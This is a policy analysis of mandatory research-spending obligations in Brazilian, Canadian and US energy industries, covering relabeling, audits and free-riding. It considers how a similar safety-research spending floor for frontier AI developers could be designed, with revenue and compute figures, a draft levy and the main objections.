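Inspectors can easily apply a specific exclusion, such as Canada's for drilling, which supported the tax authorities in the Hibernia case. General definitions of research are weaker. Chen and colleagues say that companies could easily influence which products counted as high-tech under the Chinese programme. Under Brazil's electricity law, projects should include work on the environment, training and technological development, which is broad enough to cover a green building. A list of excluded spending, such as standard software and routine maintenance, would probably catch more relabeling than a better description of research, though companies would soon learn to describe their projects differently.

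In 2008 China moved InnoCom certification from local science officials to a joint process involving the national science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax authorities. Companies had to apply and undergo a special audit. Chen and colleagues argue that this made relabeling harder than under a tax credit open to everyone, because officials could concentrate on fewer companies. They estimate that a quarter of reported research was relabeled in the years after the change, so the audits did not stop it.

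Their argument about concentrating audits applies to Brazil's oil research obligation. Petrobras owed about two-thirds of it in 2025, so ANP could cover most of the money by examining that one company closely. ANEEL would need to inspect many more companies to cover a similar share of the electricity research obligation.

ANEEL's strategic calls involve outsiders earlier because other public bodies help choose the theme. TCU's auditors thought this kept money away from companies' internal problems. That is plausible, since a customer-records project would not fit a call on energy storage. But the evidence they cite is that companies spent more during the calls, which doesn't show whether the projects were more useful to others.

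ANP requires oil companies to spend part of their mandatory research money at universities and research institutes, so a company cannot relabel its own salaries or equipment as research within that share. The company can still pay a university for routine tests, or for a study that only the company can use. The rule can also discourage useful trials, as Ofgem's limit on British distributors' internal costs seems to have done.

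Brazil's power companies generally do not have to publish their research results. If they did, other utilities could see whether a project was useful to them, and outsiders could see whether it was research. ANEEL told TCU that it kept final reports private to protect inventions, some of which were awaiting patents. The auditors accepted that reason for projects with a patent application but not for the rest. About 4,200 approved projects had produced only 325 patents and licences, so even if each came from a different project, the reason would apply to fewer than one project in twelve. The auditors proposed that the court order ANEEL to study how to make the projects more open.

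The auditors suggested copying CNPq, Brazil's national research council. In a 2021 call for proposals, CNPq restricted access to results only when researchers explicitly asked, and then for five years. Suppliers would probably welcome that protection, because some had told GESEL that having to give up their intellectual property discouraged them from joining projects. The auditors expected openness to lead to more innovation, but they had no evidence on whether it would also reduce relabeling.

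## Why could these industries be made to pay, and does the same hold for AI developers?

Safeguards against relabeling matter only if a government can make companies pay. Six conditions made this easier in energy and mining. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, meet few of these conditions. The table compares these developers with the companies under Brazil's rules.

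| Condition | Power distributors | Power generators | Oil producers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state grants the right to operate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulated prices let companies recover the cost | Yes | Mostly no | No | No |
| Rivals that don't pay cannot undercut those that do | Yes | Only in part, as wind and solar were exempt | Yes, as the world market sets the price | No |
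| Assets cannot move | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Companies already report revenue to a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| Companies did little research before | Probably | Unclear | Not Petrobras | No |

### Conditions the schemes could do without

Price regulation helps governments impose these obligations but isn't necessary. Brazilian generators compete to sell their power and oil producers sell at a world price, so neither can count on recovering the cost from customers. They have to pay anyway, and their owners absorb the cost. They can't easily escape the obligation, because an oil company that dislikes the research clause can refuse to bid for the next field but can't move the one it already has.

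A concession is a convenient place to write the duty, but a legislature can also charge an industry that operates without concessions. In 1996, the US Congress authorised a propane research and education council that collects a charge on every gallon. Companies owe the charge when they add the gas's warning smell or import the gas. Propane sellers compete with one another, but the charge applies to both domestic and imported gas.

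Under Brazil's electricity rule, generators that owed 1% of their revenue competed with wind and solar plants that owed nothing. A 1% difference is too small to explain why wind and solar grew, but every sale they won reduced the revenue subject to the obligation.

A scheme can work without revenue reports if it fixes the sum in advance, as Chile's lithium contract with SQM does. Revenue reports also don't guarantee payment. Brazil's power companies reported their revenue to ANEEL, but no agency checked their payments to the state against those reports.

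Whether such a rule achieves anything depends on how much research companies were already doing. British distributors did so little that Ofgem's modest allowance roughly tripled their research spending, whereas Newfoundland's rule probably added almost nothing at Terra Nova, where Mobil already planned to spend more than the rule required.

### The American pipeline surcharge

Competition wore away American gas pipelines' research charge even though the pipelines had immovable assets and a price regulator. The Gas Research Institute planned research for the whole industry and paid laboratories and universities to carry it out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, approved the institute's first programme in 1978. FERC described this decline in *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposal to rescue the scheme.

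Until 1992 every member pipeline added the same charge to each unit of gas it carried and passed the money to the institute. This cost the pipelines nothing as long as customers paid the full regulated price. But from the late 1980s some customers could demand discounts, while each pipeline still owed the institute a fixed yearly sum. Shareholders had to cover any part of that sum that discounted customers would not pay. Two pipeline companies, ANR and United Gas, gave this as their reason for leaving the institute, and the institute feared that others would follow.

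In 1993 FERC approved a compromise that let pipelines remove the research charge from a customer's price before discounting anything else, and required them to hand over only what they collected. This protected shareholders, but made the charge voluntary in practice and left more of the cost with customers who had no other supplier and so got no discount. William Hogan, a professor who sat on the institute's board, told FERC that voluntary funding created a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from the research whether or not they pay, so everyone has a reason to stop paying.

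FERC then proposed a charge on all gas in interstate pipelines, with no discounts, whether or not the pipeline was a member of the institute. That would have stopped pipelines from undercutting one another on the charge, though gas would still have competed with fuels that carried no charge. Opposition forced a settlement instead, under which pipelines could keep discounting and the industry's funding would shrink to zero, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998).

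| Year | Industry funding under the settlement |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $164m |
| 1999 | $132m |
| 2000 | $98m |
| 2001 | Up to $70m |
| 2002–2004 | Up to $60m a year |
| From 2005 | None required |

In 2004 the institute's successor asked for a new charge that would raise $48m a year. FERC rejected the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) because the successor had inherited the institute's promise to stop. FERC did not rule on whether the research was worth the money. The opponents included industrial gas users and state consumer advocates, so the charge had lost the support of many of the customers it was supposed to benefit.

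### How AI developers compare

A frontier AI developer does not extract a public resource or run a local monopoly. In the United States it needs no concession to build or sell a model, and no regulator sets its prices.

The lack of price regulation is not a serious obstacle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3bn and adjusted operating income of $1.6bn in the first half of 2026, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). A duty of 1% of revenue would have cost $163m, about a tenth of that income. In a loss-making year, investors would pay. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6bn and its operating loss at more than $8bn, so a duty of $46m would have added less than 1% to the loss.

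Rivals are a bigger problem, because companies in several countries build and sell capable models, and a national rule might not reach them all. A 1% cost is unlikely to decide who wins a customer. By comparison, Anthropic says that one new model in September 2026 cut the cost of a task by about 40%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Developers have more reason to worry about being slowed down. The same article reports that customers want more computing than Anthropic has, so computing set aside for safety research cannot serve customers or train the next model.

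Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to slow down. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus to mean that it will not do so alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A company has an interest in telling investors that it will not hold back, but pipeline companies acted on the same logic when they left the institute.

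AI computing is easier to move than an oil field, but contracts limit a developer's ability to leave its suppliers. Anthropic rents several kinds of chip from many suppliers, and it can train a model in any data centre with enough of the right ones. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of its computing deals at about $800bn. Most are hard to cancel. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments into the 2030s whether or not it uses the capacity, but from early 2027 it can end a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5bn, on 90 days' notice. These contracts commit Anthropic to its suppliers, but not necessarily to a particular country.

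### Revenue that a regulator can see

Until recently, most public figures for the specialist AI developers came from company statements or unnamed sources. This began to change when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. It priced its shares on 18 November. OpenAI may list as early as next year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

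OpenAI's accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from audited documents and said the Financial Times had verified them, but Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, still found them hard to interpret. Google and Meta have long published audited accounts, but these cover whole groups that earn most of their money from advertising.

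The choice of revenue figure also matters much more for a company growing this fast. Khaleej Times gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of October, which projects recent sales over a full year, as $81bn. Its actual revenue in the twelve months to September was about $35bn, according to thezvi. A 1% duty would be $810m on the first figure and about $350m on the second. Oil and power regulators avoid this gap because they charge companies on past sales.

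A securities regulator can make a company publish reliable revenue figures, but it does not check what the company spends on safety. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides to divide it among training, research and serving customers. An inspector could therefore calculate what Anthropic owed more easily than check whether it had paid.

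### Raising the total or changing the mix

The biggest difference between AI developers and utilities is that AI developers already spend heavily on research. The table gives Zitron's figures for OpenAI and Tom's Hardware's estimates for Anthropic. The Anthropic estimates cover only computing for training, research and internal use, not researchers' pay.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research spending | Share of revenue |
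|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.70bn | $7.81bn | 211% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn | $19.18bn | 147% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16bn | At least $1.20bn | At least 103% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29bn | At least $5.93bn | At least 36% |

A 1% minimum for total research would not have required either company to spend more. Even a 30% minimum would not have affected Anthropic in the first half of 2026, although its research spending as a share of revenue had fallen sharply because revenue grew fourteenfold. Brazil's requirement was meaningful because power companies do little research voluntarily.

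Much of this spending is also unlike a utility's research. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59bn for research and development in 2025, more than half of its total, and Zitron thinks most of this was the cost of training models. A training run is partly an experiment, but it also produces what the company sells. Similarly, Canada's Tax Court refused to count an oil well as research because the owners had drilled it mainly to develop the field.

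Only a minimum for safety research would therefore change what AI developers do. Safety research here means work on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding and limiting the harm they could cause. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and spends 50 on research, including 2 on safety. If a government requires it to spend 5 on safety, it has three ways to find the other 3:

- It can raise its research budget to 53.
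- It can keep the budget at 50 and move 3 from making its models more capable.
- It can keep doing the same work and call 3 more of it safety research.

An energy scheme appears to fail if companies only move money between research projects, because their total research spending doesn't rise. A government may, however, want AI developers to move money from capabilities to safety research, because this would add safety work and slightly slow the growth of the capabilities that cause concern. Additionality in an AI scheme would therefore have to mean extra safety research rather than extra research overall.

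Relabeling would be harder to catch among AI developers. Chen and colleagues found relabeling in China because companies' office costs dropped when their reported research rose. If a developer really moved money from capability research to safety, its other research spending would fall by the same amount, so its accounts would look the same as those of a developer that had only changed the labels.

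Many projects serve both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Testing whether a model can break into computers may reveal a danger, and it also shows the company how good its product is at computer security.

In 1997 FERC tried to limit the compulsory charge for gas research to "core" projects, which mainly benefited gas consumers as a group, but had trouble separating them from the rest. The institute had already identified $90m of such work, including environmental, safety and basic research. Of the institute's twelve departments, FERC found that two probably belonged in the core programme, four probably didn't, and six might contain some of each. It planned to review individual core projects every year, and asked the institute to propose the dividing line. The institute did not sell gas, whereas an AI developer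 that drew its own line would gain directly from a broad definition of safety.

The current mix may still be a problem, even though the line is hard to draw. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning in the prospectus that using AI to speed up research may advance the company's models faster than its safety work. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't a forecast, and AI might speed up safety research too. But Hogan's argument about free riders applies to safety findings that any developer could use, and a company under pressure from rivals has little reason to pay for those.

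A floor tied to revenue could also grow faster than anyone could spend it well. For Anthropic, 1% of revenue would have risen from about $12m in the first half of 2025 to $163m a year later. Jamasb and Pollitt warned that research capacity takes time to build, and this would matter more here than it did for utilities. Brazil's power companies built up large unspent balances even under a much steadier obligation.

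### Levers that governments do have

A government could create something like a concession by requiring a licence to train or sell the most capable AI models. Oil and lithium companies get access to a resource in return for their obligations, but AI developers would get only permission to do what they can now do freely. The licence would therefore be more like ordinary regulation than a bargain, and developers would probably resist it more strongly. Timing would also matter, since the NAFTA ruling made Canada pay for adding a research rule to projects already under way.

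Permits for data centres and their power supply have the advantage that buildings and grid connections can't move, but a developer that rents its computing does not hold the permits. A research condition would fall on the owner of the data centre, which may serve thousands of customers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The owner could pass the cost on in the rent, as a utility does in its bills, but the government would need a way to direct that cost to the tenants developing frontier AI. Export licences for advanced chips could reach buyers abroad, but only while those buyers had no good alternative supplier.

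Government contracts avoid some of these problems, since a company accepts the conditions when it chooses to bid. As with China's tax threshold, companies can ignore the conditions if the reward is too small. Anthropic says it has 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, including more than half of the 500 largest American companies, according to Khaleej Times. A developer with that many private customers could afford to lose some public ones, although it might still value government work for other reasons, such as reputation.

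There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could examine each one closely. ANP, Brazil's oil regulator, has a similar advantage because Petrobras owes a large share of the country's oil research obligation. But an AI regulator would need to hire people who understood the work, which would be difficult at public salaries.

A common rule may also be easier to agree on when there are few companies, especially if they object mainly to acting alone. But a small group can bargain effectively over the rule's terms. In the gas industry, about a year of talks turned a plan for a permanent charge into an agreement to end the charge.

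## What would an AI safety spending floor modelled on these rules contain?

No government appears to require AI developers to spend a fixed share of their revenue, research budget or computing on safety research. Researchers have proposed such shares, and OpenAI once promised to commit one. Some laws and bills already identify large developers by revenue or would require them to accept outside audits, so a legislature could reuse those provisions in a spending floor.

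### Proposals for a fixed share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, called for at least one third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is the best-known figure for a spending floor, and it remains a recommendation.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. The pledge also had a weak base because it covered only the computing power secured by 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be 2% of the new total.

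The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026 and calls tentative. Developers would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough that the group would not mind if all of it in effect went to capability research. A developer could meet the safety requirement by giving computing to outside safety nonprofits. The 70% minimum would roughly reverse Anthropic's current split, since Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at most 27% of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

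Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the extra safety computing should come from. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the computing that this research would eventually free up for customers. In his baseline, taking it from capability research does less harm if that research already uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing. One developer's accounts show at least 73% going to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the extra safety computing should come from capability research. However, the model describes a scenario, takes many of its numbers from the AI Futures Project, and assumes that developers start by giving 5% of their computing to safety.

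Other proposals would slow development without setting a spending share. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants to move resources towards safety only after automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in an essay of 30 November 2026, proposed mandatory testing and a ban on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) lists five principles for legislation from the essay, and none of them sets a spending share. Anthropic did move more than 100 extra employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, or about 2% of the 5,300 people it employed in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

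Congress has passed very little on AI. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected bills up to August lists one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so a spending floor would need many Republican votes.

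### Rules that already use revenue or audits

American proposals often define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500m. A House discussion draft of June 2026 used this threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced part of it as a bill that would require independent audits, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

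Illinois legislators passed a bill that would require audits of developers above the same threshold. It was still awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the House draft.

Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill covers companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. The spending test includes developers that train powerful models before they earn much revenue. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly.

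Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07bn, the limit would be about $390m.

These rules determine which companies are covered and what they can lose, but let the companies decide how much to spend on safety. A spending floor could reuse the $500m threshold but apply only to revenue above it. If a company that crossed the threshold owed 1% of all its revenue, its obligation would jump from nothing to $5m, and Chinese companies reacted strongly to a similar jump in their tax bills.

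### Brazil's rule applied to AI developers

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70bn. A month earlier Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65bn. Anthropic's accounts now support the Reuters figure. Financial Express gives the company's revenue for July to September as $16.96bn, or about $68bn a year. The table applies Brazil's 1% duty and its rules for dividing the research money to the two reported figures, with results in millions of dollars.

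| Destination | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own projects (40%) | 280 | 260 |
| National science fund (40%) | 280 | 260 |
| Government ministry (20%) | 140 | 130 |
| Total | 700 | 650 |

If a safety researcher costs $1m a year, including computing, $1.35bn would pay for 1,350 of them for a year. This is hard to compare with current spending, because estimates of that spending depend heavily on the definition of safety research.

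Copying the split would be a mistake, though, because the government would receive $810m of the $1.35bn, and Brazil's government left most of its share unspent. If a ministry spent only 2.3% of its money on research, as Brazil's energy ministry did, its $270m share would fund about $6m of research.

The company's own share is 0.4% of revenue. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that was $65m, or 0.7% of its computing bill. Anthropic very probably spends more than that on safety already, in which case the duty would add nothing, as probably happened at Newfoundland's Terra Nova field.

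### A draft in two parts

A better floor would therefore separate money that leaves the company from research the company does itself. Each part requires the same seven choices that every energy scheme required.

| Choice | Levy for an independent fund | Duty on the developer's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Previous year's audited AI revenue above $500m | This year's spending on computing |
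| Rate | 1% | 5% at first |
| Who chooses projects | Outside reviewers, through open competitions | The developer |
| What counts | Safety research with published results | The same, but not monitoring, security or tests the law already requires |
| Who checks | The fund's auditors | Evaluators with access to the company, within 120 days |
| Unspent money | Stays in the fund, outside the state budget | Goes to the fund after 18 months, plus 30% |
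| Sanction | Interest on late payments, and fines for false returns | Fines for false returns |

The levy would be based on past sales, as oil and power regulators' charges are, because auditors can check them. A company like Google would have to report its AI revenue separately, and it might attribute some of that revenue to its advertising business. The duty would be based on computing because a developer can train a dangerous model without having any sales. Computing is also easier to measure than researchers' time, although a company that owns its data centres would have to put a fair price on using them.

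The rates are harder to choose. The table shows how much Anthropic would have had to spend at different rates in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.29bn and its computing bill was $8.95bn, of which at least $5.93bn went to training, research and internal use.

| Rule | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $163m | 1.0% |
| 5% of computing | $448m | 2.7% |
| One third of research computing | At least $1.98bn | At least 12.1% |
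| 25% of computing | $2.24bn | 13.7% |

A 1% levy adds to safety research even if the developer already does a lot, unless the developer cuts its own work in response. A duty to use 5% of computing for safety might add nothing, because developers may already use that much and nobody outside the companies knows. Newfoundland's regulator could base its rate on national statistics. An AI regulator could spend the first year only collecting figures, then set the duty above what most developers already do.

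Developers have to run some of the research themselves because only they have full access to their unreleased models. But Brazil's auditors found projects that seemed to serve only the company paying for them, so the levy would send the rest of the money to a fund for which universities, nonprofits and small companies compete. New York's energy research agency also chooses projects by competition. Developers that pay the levy should not be able to win money from the fund, or it would become another way for them to pay for their own work.

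**What counts.** In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applied to everything a developer ran, monitoring would take up a sixth of its computing, more than three times the 5% duty. If monitoring counted, the developer would meet the duty without doing any research.

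Mathur reports that Anthropic recently fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. This work makes a dangerous leak less likely, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A law can require monitoring and security directly and reserve the spending floor for research that other developers could use. A list of exclusions, like the one in Canada's tax rule on drilling, would be easier to enforce than a broad definition of safety.

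**Who checks.** ANEEL, Brazil's electricity regulator, took about two and a half years to assess a finished project, against a limit of 120 days. AI developers replace their models within months, so a decision that slow could concern a model no longer in use. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want outsiders to have employee-like access inside AI companies, and these outsiders could check computing records while a project is running. The regulator should choose them and the company should pay for them, because an auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

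**Unspent money and sanctions.** Charging interest at the benchmark rate did not make Brazil's power companies spend the money, so the draft copies the 30% surcharge in Petrobras's transfer-of-rights contract. If Anthropic owed $448m of computing and used only $348m, it would pay the fund $130m, which is the $100m shortfall plus 30%. In Brazil such payments go to the Treasury, which gives the state an incentive to let companies underspend.

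The duty should apply only to future years, and research done anywhere in the world should count towards it, to avoid the kind of treaty claim that Canada lost over Newfoundland's rule.

### Fast growth

OpenAI's finance chief, quoted by Sherwood News in 2026, put the company's annualized revenue at $6bn in 2024 and over $20bn in 2025. A 1% duty would have risen from $60m to over $200m in a year, and would now be $700m on the figure that Axios reported. The supply of people who can do safety research would not grow that fast. The table assumes that OpenAI could spend $60m well at the start and that its capacity doubled at each step, which is generous. It treats each duty as a full year's and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

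| Date | Duty | Spent | Unspent balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2025 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| September 2026 | 700 | 240 | 540 |

The balance would be more than twice what OpenAI could spend in a year, yet it would still be within Brazil's two-year limit, which here would be $900m. A limit based on past obligations works for a utility whose revenue changes slowly, but for an AI developer it rises almost as fast as the balance. The draft's 18-month deadline avoids this problem.

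Anthropic's accounts show the same mismatch. Its trailing twelve-month revenue rose by about 1,200% in the year to September 2026, while its headcount rose by about 170%. A 1% duty would have grown from about $14,000 to $66,000 per employee.

Computing grows more slowly than revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by 329% and its revenue by about 1,200%, so a computing-based duty on its own research would have roughly quadrupled, while a revenue-based duty would have grown thirteenfold. Fourfold growth is still very fast, but a team can use extra computing by running larger experiments, without hiring in proportion.

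The levy would grow quickly. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.59bn in 2025 and $33.24bn for January to September 2026. After the $500m allowance, Anthropic would have owed the fund $41m in 2026 and would owe at least $327m in 2027. Basing the levy on the previous year's revenue would give the fund a year's warning, but the fund would still have to save a good part of the money. Colombia moved unspent science money to transport projects, so an independent trustee should hold the savings, and the law should allow the fund several years to spend them. A cap on yearly increases would limit the savings, but it would also reduce the research money available later.

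In Gan's model, it is best to spend more of the safety computing early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The AI Futures Project would instead begin at about 5%, adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the share. Gan's argument is sound if computing is the main thing safety research lacks, but weaker if the research also needs people who take years to train, so a low starting rate seems better for the first year or two, as long as the law sets a date for reviewing it.

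### Objections

**Safety and capability research overlap.** The AI Futures Project thinks that most research will mix the two and that a regulator could not reliably separate them. It proposes publishing the research, so that a developer that used the reserved computing for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Even so, the group assumes in its forecast that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% for capability research.

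Publication also has drawbacks. A company may keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the results less relevant to its real models. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for more. Some findings, such as a reliable way to defeat a safeguard, would also be dangerous to publish immediately. These exceptions would let some ordinary product work pass as safety research, and relabeling is already hard to detect. In Gan's simulations, a fixed share does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities, which is another reason to review the rate regularly.

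A spending floor can lead developers to cut back to the minimum. One that now gives 8% of its computing to safety might decide that 5% is enough once the law requires only that much. The evidence from energy companies is inconclusive. Brazil's power companies spent more than the minimum in four of the nine years to 2019, but many were spending balances left over from earlier years. Forbidding developers to reduce their share from one year to the next would make every voluntary increase permanent, so careful managers would avoid making one. It seems better to publish each developer's share, so that staff, customers and investors can see a cut, and to let companies count extra spending towards later years, as Brazil's oil rules do.

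**AI safety work may not be short of money.** Anthropic had $131bn on hand in October 2026, according to thezvi, and its customers want more computing power than it can supply. A few hundred million dollars would not change much there. This is a good objection to a floor set in dollars, and it is why the draft sets the developer's own duty in computing power. Computing power alone may not be enough, since Anthropic also moved staff and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security.

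Money matters more to researchers outside the companies, because few universities can afford large experiments. But these researchers also need access to the newest models, and developers could refuse it even to those with grants. The law would have to require developers to give grant holders supervised access, or much of the levy would pay for research on older and weaker systems.
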